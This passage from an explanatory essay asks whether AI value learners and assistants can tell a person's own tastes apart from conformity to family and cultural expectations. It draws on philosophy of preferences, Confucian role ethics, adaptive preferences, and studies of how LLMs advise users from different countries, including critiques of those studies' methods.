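Other researchers build the split into their definitions. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) models how people work out which norms exist. It treats norms as constraints that everyone shares and preferences as specific to individuals. If everybody in a village wanted to look after their parents, the model would tend to class that wish as a norm. Similarly, some theories of welfare count only what economists call self-regarding preferences, which leave out concern for other people, and by that measure Ana prefers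 music.

Some economists and philosophers have also proposed "laundering" preferences, by correcting them for mistakes or ignoring choices that people made in bad conditions. Whether this discounts conformity depends on whether family pressure counts as a bad condition. Edelman and colleagues argue that preferences alone can't settle this, and that it takes an outside judgement about what is good for people.

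### Wanting to do what others expect

Much of the second premise is easy to accept. Many of Miller's Indian participants reported satisfaction and a sense of choice when they did what others expected, and plenty of Americans would say the same about sitting with a sick friend. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish following a norm because it is convenient from caring about other people as part of one's values, as a parent cares about a child. They criticise most alignment methods for assuming that preferences are "asocial", or independent of norms and other people's preferences.

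Sen (1977) made a similar criticism of economics in *Rational Fools*. Economics gives each person a single ranking of options, which is supposed to show their interests, their welfare, what they think they should do and what they will actually do. Sen thought someone who never distinguished these would be a bit of a fool.

In one of his examples, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy politely tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first complains that this is unfair. The second asks which apple he would have taken, and the first says the small one, of course. The second then asks why he is complaining, since that is the one he got.

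If the first boy had wanted his friend to enjoy the large apple, which would be sympathy, he would have had nothing to complain about. His anger suggests that he would have taken the small apple out of commitment, because good manners required it. A value learner that saw him take it would infer that he likes small apples. Peacock argues that sympathy and commitment differ in the person's reason for acting, rather than in how much welfare they expect to get. An engineer would therefore need to know why the boy takes the small apple, and watching him do it repeatedly wouldn't show why.

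Sen proposed replacing the single ranking with several rankings and a ranking of those rankings, which he called a metaranking. Ana has one ranking of subjects by taste and another that includes her family's hopes, and she would rather act on the second, while Ben would rather act on his tastes. A metaranking describes this difference without treating either student's tastes as the true self.

### Can values be inseparable from roles?

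On the constitutive view, some people's values can't be specified apart from their roles, so Ana would have no ranking by taste alone. The view's best-known defenders are the American philosophers Henry Rosemont and Roger Ames, who developed Confucian role ethics. In *Confucian Role Ethics*, Rosemont (2011) wanted to contrast Confucianism with a presupposition that he thought nearly all Western ethical theories share. *On Confucian Role Ethics* quotes his and Ames's alternative, which sees people as "constituted by the roles they live rather than as individual selves". On this view, a woman is a daughter, a sister, a neighbour and a student, and nothing remains of her without her roles.

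Rosemont and Ames don't think this implies that she values whatever her parents expect. *Role Ethics and Criticism* points out that Ames judges how well people live their roles by standards such as harmony and growth. *Achieving Personal Identity in Confucian Role Ethics* (2010) describes Confucius as both made up of his relationships and an "always critical political consultant". In the *Classic of Family Reverence*, which Rosemont and Ames translated, Confucius firmly denies that a son is good simply because he obeys his father, and says the son has to object if his father is about to do wrong.

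A daughter can therefore believe that being a good daughter means telling her father he is wrong about medicine. Her values depend on her role but differ from what he expects. Her roles may also conflict, if her music teacher hopes she will perform and her father hopes she won't. Role ethicists can deny that a separate inner self makes the decision. But a list of everyone's expectations wouldn't be enough to predict it, so even on the constitutive view, a value learner has something to learn about her in particular.

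Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) reach a related view from AI research in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*. They propose that people decide what to do much as a language model continues a text, by working out what someone like them usually does in that kind of situation. On this view, someone who says they like rock music is completing a pattern from their memories, their circumstances and the norms of their groups, rather than reporting a ranking stored in their head. Preferences then result from social life rather than existing before it.

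On this theory, weighing options and picking the best is also a norm. Economists learn to do it, and journals reject their papers if they don't. Elsewhere people may decide differently and do well. Leibo and colleagues mention a study of bow makers among the Hadza, who get most of their meat by hunting with bows. Even the experts didn't know about some of the design trade-offs, and many explained their choices by saying things like "it is the Hadza way".

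The main argument for the theory is its simplicity. Leibo and colleagues say it can explain everything that theories of rational choice explain, using one mechanism and without assuming preferences from the start. But that mechanism requires a mind that has already absorbed its culture's knowledge, which is a lot to assume. The theory also doesn't show that people lack private preferences. A boy who learned to like rock from his friends really does like it, and his parents may still want him to turn it off. Leibo and colleagues also deny that people simply conform.

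The theory applies to all cultures. If it is right, a Californian's taste in pens is as social as a Japanese student's, and people learn to be independent selves just as they learn to be interdependent ones. The idea of a self with its own ready-made tastes would then be cultural, as the argument's conclusion suggests, but it would be as inaccurate about Americans as about anyone else.

### Private likings outside the West

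People in interdependent settings regularly report preferences that differ from what others expect of them. The students in Mumbai rated everyday objects about as consistently as Californians did, then often chose something other than what they had rated highest. Japanese fathers wanted paternity leave but didn't take it. Japanese has everyday words for this difference, *honne* for what a person really feels and *tatemae* for the face they show in public. Most of the researchers who split clicks into interest and conformity worked in Beijing.

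Someone who accepts the strong conclusion could reply that researchers create these likings by asking about them. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people often construct preferences when asked for them. That could well be true of gel pens, but it is much less plausible for the Druze wives who thought it unfair that their husbands could decide whom they visited.

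So the strong conclusion is probably false, at least as a claim about whole cultures. But cultures do seem to differ in which side of the split people regard as the real person. On Markus and Kitayama's account, tastes define an independent self but not an interdependent one. A Californian and a Japanese observer could agree that a student loves music and studies medicine for her family, but disagree about which fact matters more to who she is. An engineer who calls music her "real interest" is adopting the independent view of the self.

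### Separating two influences doesn't say how much each should count

An engineer could accept all this and still want to separate taste from conformity. Suppose a system scores each option as interest + *w* × conformity. Setting *w* to 0 ignores conformity, and setting it to 1 counts it in full. For predicting clicks, *w* should be 1 if the model is right, because conformity causes clicks. But predicting what someone will do is different from judging what would be good for them, and no amount of click data can determine what *w* should be for that judgement.

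This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that drawing the distinction already imposes a culture's values, but it matters how the engineer draws it. Sorting influences by origin, so that anything Ana got from her family counts as conformity, misdescribes her before anyone has chosen a value for *w*. The engineer could instead sort them by how the person regards them, so that Ana's wish to please her mother counts as hers and Ben's fear of his father doesn't count as his.

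People who disagree with a norm have the most to lose if engineers drop the distinction between private values and conformity. A system that took the low employment of young Saudi wives in 2018 as evidence of what couples wanted would have shown husbands little about women's jobs, helping to maintain a norm that most of the husbands in the Riyadh experiment privately rejected. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more generally that many norms are oppressive and can shape people's preferences in ways that seem contrary to their interests.

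### Preferences that adapt to what is allowed

When a norm shapes a preference in this way, asking people what they privately want may not reveal the problem. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox is no longer frustrated, but few people would say he is as well off as if he had eaten them. Philosophers call such preferences adaptive. A student whose parents would never allow a career in music might gradually lose interest in it. She would then sincerely say she prefers medicine, and her answer would not distinguish her from someone who had always preferred it.

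Elster thought the trouble with such preferences was that they change without the person noticing, unlike when someone decides, for good reasons, to stop wanting what they can't have. This test is hard to apply because people rarely know how they acquired their tastes. It also applies beyond families that expect obedience. An American teenager may, without noticing, lose interest in living near her parents because her friends would think it childish.

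The philosopher Martha Nussbaum looked instead at what people had adapted to. *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes Jayamma, a woman in Kerala who carried bricks for decades for less than men earned, with no chance of promotion, and didn't regard this as wrong. Nussbaum argued that everyone should have certain basic capabilities, such as bodily health and control over one's surroundings, whether or not they have learned to live without them. By this standard, being content with a medical career is no cause for alarm, because a doctor's life can include all of these capabilities. But there is cause for alarm when a daughter-in-law believes that she should eat last and goes hungry.

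In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader also defined adaptive preferences by their effect on basic flourishing, but warned against assuming that people who have them can't think for themselves. A woman who accepts an unfair rule may be choosing the best option available to her, and may object to the rule in private. Khader wanted outsiders to work out with the people concerned whether a preference is harmful and what to do about it. This approach makes it harder to use adaptive preferences to justify overruling people whose culture seems too obedient.

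Feminist philosophers who write about relational autonomy try to accept both that relationships make people who they are and that some relationships hold them back. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, who edited the collection *Relational Autonomy* (2000), use the term for a family of theories. On some of them, a woman is autonomous if she would still endorse her motives after thinking them over. On others, that isn't enough if she has accepted a norm that implies she matters less than other people. Ana would count as autonomous on the first kind of theory. Whether she does on the second depends on what her parents taught her, since she can want to make them proud and still think her own life matters as much as theirs.

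### Three designs for a value learner

An AI system that advises students about university could discount conformity, count it in full or ask each student how they regard it. The table shows how well off Ana and Ben would each be after taking the system's advice. It uses the same numbers as before (Ana gains 3 from meeting the expectation, and Ben loses 3 by defying it).

| Design | Advice | Ana | Ben |
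|---|---|---|---|
| Discount conformity | Music for both | 6 | 3 |
| Count it in full | Medicine for both | 7 | 4 |
| Ask | Medicine for Ana; for Ben, try to change his parents' minds, then music | 7 | 6 if it works, 4 if he falls back on medicine |

Discounting conformity makes both Ana and Ben worse off, although it is supposed to serve people like Ben. He is worse off because his parents still mind, and the system has not accounted for what they will do. Counting conformity in full gives both students the better of their two options, but Ben still faces an expectation he would like to be rid of.

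The first design does better if the system can influence the expectation. Suppose a university is deciding whether to stop consulting parents about their children's courses, and that stopping would make the expectation disappear. Each student like Ben would gain 2 and each student like Ana would lose 1. If a share *p* of students are like Ana and the rest are like Ben, the average gain is 2 − 3*p*, so the change helps on average only if fewer than two-thirds of students are like Ana. The university can't learn *p* from the students' choices, since Ana and Ben choose alike.

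Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tested a chatbot that interviews people about their values. It asked 500 Americans how an AI system should answer difficult questions, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. People tended to begin with slogans, rules or goals. The chatbot then asked what they paid attention to when making such a choice themselves, or what good a rule was meant to protect. It was meant to keep only the considerations that the person saw as part of living well, and to drop those that were a means to something else. Of the participants, 97% arrived at a description of a value, and 89% felt that the process represented them well.

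This method doesn't require people to be individualists. One value it recorded was helping the girl find people in her life with more wisdom and experience. If Ana said that she looks for ways to honour what her parents have done for her, the chatbot would presumably keep that as a value. If Ben said that his parents would stop paying his rent, the chatbot would leave that out because it concerns only a means to something else. That describes his values correctly, but an adviser also has to know about the rent. Otherwise it might advise him to study music when doing so would leave him with nowhere to live.

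Klingefjord and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how well their method would work in countries with very different cultures, such as Nigeria, China or the United Arab Emirates. Being asked to explain one's own values may also suit some people better than others. Tomio, who was bewildered by a question about his sandwich, might be even more bewildered if a chatbot asked what he paid attention to when choosing one. He might prefer a system that had learned he likes turkey without asking him to explain his choice.

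The answers also depend on how the question is worded. Kanwal and Tran cite the well-known finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even if the odds are the same. The same student could likewise give different answers to "Do you want to honour your parents' hopes?" and "Are your parents pressuring you?"

Kanwal and Tran suggest that an AI system should also leave people with lives they will endorse by the preferences they have later. But people come to like what they have chosen, so the student might later endorse either medicine or music. Kanwal and Tran recognise that when preferences change, someone has to decide which ones count, and they add other limits, including one on manipulation.

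### One person at a time

Averaging people's answers would undo much of the benefit of asking. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, gives the example of 60% of raters who like direct answers and 40% who like careful qualifications. A model trained on the average will be direct with everyone. If 60% of students were like Ben, a system trained the same way might encourage all of them, including Ana, to stand up to their parents. Giving each country its own settings would help only a little, since people in the same country differ so much.

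But learning about individuals doesn't by itself reveal why they conform. A system that studied only Ben's choices, however closely, would conclude that he wants to be a doctor. Gârbacea also warns of value lock-in, where a system satisfies people's present preferences so well that they never have a reason to reconsider them. Her proposals include letting users see, correct and delete what a system has learned about them. She also wants systems to learn what people want their preferences to be, which is close to Sen's idea of a metaranking. Ben could then tell the system that his application to medical school isn't evidence of what he likes.

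Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would give up preferences as the target for AI systems. They want these systems to meet standards that suit their role and that the people affected should agree on. In their view, a good assistant wouldn't be too sure what somebody wants, and wouldn't carry a preference from one setting to another without good reason. It would also accept that some options can't be compared. For example, a student may find that love of music and duty to her parents are good in such different ways that neither outweighs the other. Numbers like Ana's 7 and 6 would then be misleading, and the assistant should help the student think rather than tell her what she truly wants.

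This avoids deciding in advance how much conformity counts, but people may also disagree about what makes a good assistant. Some families would expect an assistant to suggest talking to one's parents before choosing a degree, and others would consider that intrusive. A shared assistant makes the problem worse. If Ben's parents pay for the account and can read what the assistant has learned about him, he has good reason to tell it that he has always wanted to be a doctor, whether or not that is true.

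## Do AI systems favour the individual over the relationship?

Most students who ask an AI system whether to study medicine will use a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. These assistants were not built to distinguish people like Ana from people like Ben, and critics suspect that they tend to tell everyone to follow their own wishes. That advice would suit Ben better than Ana, because he only wants to avoid the consequences of defying his parents, while she wants to do what her family hopes for.

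### Where a tilt could come from

Developers first train a language model to predict text, much of it from the internet. English text leans towards the norms of WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) societies. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) suggests that advice leans further that way because much of it comes from self-help books, relationship forums and therapy transcripts. People who are happy to do what their parents want also have little reason to ask a forum about it, so the training text probably contains more about children like Ben than about children like Ana.

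Developers then adjust the model, usually with human feedback. Raters compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers train the assistant to give answers that the second model scores highly. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) says that the raters have often been crowdworkers, tech workers and students from WEIRD populations. It also notes that companies reveal little about the process, so it is hard to know how far this is true of today's assistants.

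Hiring raters from more countries would solve only part of the problem. A comparison shows which answer a rater picked, but not why, how strongly they preferred it, or whether they were thinking of their own tastes or of the public good. Raters also usually judge answers alone. A man in Lagos who rates advice telling an eldest son to move abroad doesn't hear from the parents who would have to manage without their son.

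Written principles could also tilt an assistant towards the individual. In Constitutional AI, a method used by Anthropic, a model evaluates answers against a short list of principles, drawn partly from the UN's declaration of human rights. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale quote one principle, which is to choose the answer least likely to seem harmful or offensive "to a non-western audience". An assistant could follow this principle and still tell a daughter, politely, that her parents have no say in her career. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found only one attempt to involve the public in writing such a list, and it included only US citizens.

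### OpenAI's instructions to its models

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how it wants its models to behave. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised it around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Within limits set by OpenAI, models should serve what people value and assume that people's instructions are usually the clearest sign of it.

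This could work well for Ana. She can tell the model that making her parents proud matters more to her than music, and the model should then accept that. But if Ben asks for help with his application to medical school, his request is no better evidence of what he wants than his choice of medicine was. Instructions also reveal little about what people like Tomio want, because he would rather have a host notice what he likes than have to say it. And because instructions come from whoever is typing, the model treats Ben's parents only as people his decision affects, even if they are paying for his degree.

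OpenAI has tried to address some of these problems. According to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. A new part of the Spec covers what a model should learn from past conversations and memories, which could include a student's passing remark about music. Models should also follow relevant social norms by default and consider the circumstances of everyone affected. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that users and developers can change most of the defaults.

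The Spec warns against overdoing this. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage saying that a model undermines human agency if it "privately decides" what someone really wants. The model can point out consequences that the user has overlooked, or help the user think again before sending an angry email. But it shouldn't treat its guess about what the user will eventually decide as a decision already made. A model following this guidance could ask Ben whether he would still choose medicine if his parents didn't mind, then help with the application if he still wanted to apply.

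Calling the Spec simply individualist would therefore be unfair. It does generally leave the final decision to the user, which a family that makes decisions together might dislike. OpenAI also admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, so finding out what advice people get requires testing the models.

### Ten dilemmas

Jeripity Venkata did this in early 2026 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. One of the ten dilemmas is close to the medical student's. A student is failing a degree that their parents chose and paid for with savings and loans, and wants to leave to do something they love. The parents say they would be devastated and the family would face humiliation. In another dilemma, a newly married woman's husband and both families expect her to give up her career. In a third, an eldest child has a career opportunity abroad, but their ageing parents need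 regular support. Every dilemma ends with "What should I do?"

The supposed users came from Brazil, China, Germany, India, Japan, Mexico, Nigeria, Russia, South Korea and the United States. For the United States, the models got the dilemmas in English with no country mentioned. For each other country, they got the dilemmas in the local language, in the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and in English with that sentence. English served as the local language for Nigeria. This produced 840 answers.

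Two other language models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, scored each answer from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), with 3 as balanced. DeepSeek's separate scores averaged about 4.6 for autonomy and 2.77 for family orientation. Jeripity Venkata concluded that the tested models push people towards personal choice and away from family duty.

The autonomy score supports the first half of that conclusion, but the family score is ambiguous. The judges' instructions described only one scale, from collectivist to individualist, for all the scores. If DeepSeek used that scale for family orientation too, 2.77 would mean the answers leaned slightly towards the family.

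Using models as judges causes other problems. The two judges agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.58), and they may share the biases of the models they were judging. Their instructions included the user's country and the answer but not the dilemma, so they couldn't consider what the user had said.

This matters because several of the users say what they want. The wife writes that she doesn't want to give up her career, and the student hates the degree and feels suffocated every day. Both sound like Ben. Telling a student who is failing and miserable to think about leaving may be good advice in any country. Ana might write that she loves music but would be happier making her parents proud, and ask whether she would regret it. The audit has no dilemma like that, so it can't show whether the models would talk her out of medicine.

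### More individualist than whom?

Jeripity Venkata also compared the advice with answers to the World Values Survey, a large international survey of attitudes. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey figures for the user's country. The gap was 0.92 for GPT-5.4, 0.89 for Claude and 0.46 for Gemini. The table gives averages for seven of the countries, calculated from the audit's published scores.

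| Supposed country | Advice | Survey figure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.23 | 3.58 | 0.65 |
| Brazil | 4.13 | 3.24 | 0.89 |
| Russia | 3.96 | 2.76 | 1.20 |
| Nigeria | 3.91 | 2.05 | 1.86 |
| Japan | 3.68 | 4.11 | −0.43 |
| China | 3.65 | 2.50 | 1.15 |
| India | 3.04 | 2.22 | 0.82 |

In these figures, Russia, China and Brazil all have larger gaps than India, although Jeripity Venkata names Nigeria and India as the countries with the largest gaps. Advice to Indian users was close to balanced.

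The survey figures are doubtful. The audit benchmarks each dilemma against a single survey question, and the questions don't seem to match their labels. It uses question 45 to measure attitudes to divorce in both marriage dilemmas, but in the survey's questionnaire that question asks whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing. This would explain why Americans and Germans appear to accept divorce much less than South Koreans do. The audit uses question 71 to measure deference to authority, but that question is about confidence in the government. Some countries also score exactly 1 or 5, which under the audit's formula could happen only if everyone there had given the same extreme answer.

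The finding about Japan depends entirely on these figures. Jeripity Venkata argues that the models treated Japanese users according to an outdated stereotype, because their advice was less individualist than the survey suggested those users were. But the advice scored 3.68, well on the individualist side of the scale. If the survey figure had been 3, the same advice would have been evidence of individualist bias.

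Even accurate survey figures would be a strange standard for advice. India's figure for the dilemma about the wife's career is 1.00, so a model would have to give strongly collectivist advice to match it. That presumably means telling a woman who has just said she wants to keep her job to give it up. The average opinion in her country is a poor guide to what would satisfy her preference.

The advice scores are more informative without the survey. They suggest that all three models usually gave individualist advice on these dilemmas, but less so when the user seemed to be Indian. Some of that difference could come from the judges, who also knew the user's apparent country.

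### A norm against a preference

Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) gave models a stricter choice in *Whose Norms?*. Each of the 318,720 scenarios in their test, PACT, requires a model to either follow a cultural norm or allow a personal preference. In one, a dinner guest in India can wait for the host to begin or start while the food is hot. In another, a diner in the United States can tip 15–20% or round the bill to the nearest dollar. The researchers took the norms from two existing collections and had GPT-4o write a plausible conflicting preference for each.

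The table covers six models, most of them small. It shows how often each model allowed the preference, first with a plain prompt and then with an added instruction to balance norms and preferences.

| Model | Plain prompt | Told to balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 36% | 37% |
| Llama | 33% | 34% |
| DeepSeek | 16% | 24% |
| Qwen | 14% | 13% |
| OLMo | 2% | 3% |
| Mistral | 0% | 1% |

All six models usually followed the norm, but the rates varied a lot between tests. In a test that varied how much the models learned about people's age and gender, Llama allowed the preference between 74% and 78% of the time, whichever details it had. It would therefore be unwise to treat any of these percentages as a stable fact about a model.

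The models also paid little attention to how much a preference might matter. Averaged across models, they allowed 24.4% of minor preferences, such as saving time, and 23.5% of more serious ones, such as those about health or privacy. An adviser who gave a food allergy no more weight than impatience would be a bad adviser in any culture. (The researchers sorted preferences by keywords, so some may be in the wrong group.)

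In some scenarios, both people would rather ignore the norm. Most models allowed people to ignore it more often in these cases, but Mistral still advised following it.

Borah and colleagues also compared models before and after developers trained them to follow instructions. This training made Llama much more likely to allow preferences, and Qwen slightly more so, but made DeepSeek and Mistral more likely to follow norms. This suggests that human feedback does not always push models towards the individual.

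### What people said they would do

Borah and colleagues recruited 200 participants online in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. For each scenario, participants said what they would do themselves and what would be socially appropriate. They gave 4,098 judgments on 63 scenarios.

When the models answered the same questions, Qwen, GPT-5.4-mini and Llama chose the norm more often than people did. OLMo chose the preference more often than people did, although it had nearly always followed the norm with the plain prompt. None of the models predicted well which scenarios would divide people, and the best, GPT-5.4-mini, had a correlation of only 0.24.

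Indians were more willing to follow the preference themselves than they thought was appropriate, while Americans were less willing. If Indians were simply more attached to norms, one would expect the reverse. But the differences were modest, and many of the scenarios took place outside the participant's own country. For example, an American might think a host in India would forgive a foreigner for starting early, but still wait out of politeness.

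People also agreed with each other least about scenarios set in their own country. Borah and colleagues suggest that people see more variety in groups they belong to. A Brazilian judging a dinner in India may know little beyond the norm, while an Indian may know some families who wait for the host and others who don't. A developer who asked foreigners about Indian manners could therefore find more agreement than there is among Indians.

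### Why the two studies can disagree

Jeripity Venkata found models that favoured the individual, whereas Borah and colleagues found several that followed norms more than people did. These results are compatible because the studies covered different situations. Jeripity Venkata's audit mostly concerned careers, marriages and health, and the users described how unhappy they were. PACT is mostly about manners and everyday customs, where following the norm often requires little sacrifice. A sensible friend might tell someone both to wait for the host at dinner and to turn down an unwanted marriage. Even in the audit, the models tended to advise caution when a user wanted to tell a manager that a decision was wrong.

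The audit also let the models suggest a compromise, such as talking to the parents before leaving the degree, whereas PACT required them to pick one of two actions. Only the GPT-5.4 family appeared in both studies, and small models may handle such choices differently from the large ones in the audit.

A bigger problem for this topic is that PACT is designed to set norm and preference against each other. GPT-4o was told to write a preference in tension with the norm, so the guest always has a reason to start early, such as hot food, and never the wish to please the host. Borah and colleagues include scenarios in which the person acting favours the norm, but in these the other person prefers the alternative. Choosing "allow preference" then means giving way to somebody else, which is hardly individualistic. They left out scenarios in which both people favour the norm, because these involve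 no conflict. That is reasonable for their purposes, but it removes the cases where meeting an expectation most clearly gives both people what they want.

So neither study tested whether a model can recognise a relational preference. A better test would give models matched pairs of users who face the same expectation. In each pair, one user would say she wants to make her parents proud, and the other would say he is afraid of losing his parents' support. A model would fail if it treated the two alike.

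### What people want from AI

Developers might try to settle the question by asking people in each culture what they want from AI. In an early attempt, Ge and colleagues (2024) used the theory of independent and interdependent selves to compare Chinese, European American and African American respondents. The Chinese respondents thought it less important than the European Americans did to control AI, and more important to feel connected with it. The African Americans resembled both groups in some ways. These results don't settle the question, because someone can want to feel connected with an AI system without wanting it to take their mother's side.

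Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale looked at a larger and more open-ended set of answers, from an existing survey in which 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote a few sentences telling an imaginary AI model how it should always behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, but only 49% of people mentioned it. Most other values appeared in fewer than a quarter of the answers.

People who asked for the same thing often meant different things by it. Among those who wanted truthfulness, some wanted sources, others expert opinion, and others unpopular views. People disagreed openly about how human-like a model should be and how strict its safety limits should be. Many also distinguished between what a model should do by default and what it should do on request, a distinction a rater can't express by picking the better of two answers.

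Similar disagreements are likely over advice about families. Two people might both want a model to respect their parents, but one could mean that it should never criticise them, and the other that it should help explain a difficult decision to them kindly. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale mention a comparable case in education, where people in several countries agreed that AI should be accessible, but Nigerian participants took this to mean good answers, while Japanese and German participants took it to mean personalised answers.

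The survey participants were English-speaking crowdworkers who wrote 40 words on average, so their answers show what came to mind first and perhaps little about how they would want a model to handle a family quarrel. Two people independently sorted a sample of the answers by value and agreed only moderately. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that everyone in a country wants the same kind of assistant.

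### Stereotyping users by country

If a developer tried to correct individualist bias by having the model give more weight to family whenever a user mentions India or Nigeria, the model would still be making assumptions about users. In PACT, models already followed norms more in scenarios set in South Asia, East Asia and the Middle East than in Western or Latin American ones. Country made a difference of 7.8 percentage points on average, compared with about 1 for age and 0.7 for gender. Borah and colleagues warn that this may reflect stereotypes in the training data.

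In an invented example, 70% of students in one country and 40% in another would be better off with advice that gives a lot of weight to their families' wishes. With equal numbers from each country, a model that gave everyone this advice would be wrong for 45% of them. A model that gave it only in the first country would be wrong for 35%. Knowing the country helps, but the second model would be wrong for every student in the first country who wanted to resist their family and every student in the second who wanted to please theirs.

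Real models may benefit even less. When Borah and colleagues told models to answer as someone of the participant's country, age and gender, OLMo and Qwen came closer to how often people followed norms, but DeepSeek did worse, and Llama and GPT-5.4-mini did slightly worse. Such adjustments can also be crude. Given an Iranian custom of offering things with the right hand or both hands, one model had an older man follow it but let a younger man use his left.

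The user's language also affected the advice in the audit, but the effect differed between models. When users named their country, Claude gave slightly more collectivist advice in the local language than in English, Gemini gave slightly more individualist advice, and GPT-5.4 showed no reliable difference. The researcher used Google Translate, so awkward wording may have contributed. Still, it is hard to see why writing in Hindi should lead one company's model to infer a more collectivist preference and another's to infer a more individualist one.

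A user's country can still be useful context. If a student in Lagos mentions that her parents expect support in old age, information about how common this is in Nigeria can help a model avoid treating it as a sign of an abusive family. It can also help the model suggest ways to raise the subject that her parents are less likely to find rude. But she would have to tell the model whether she wants to support them.
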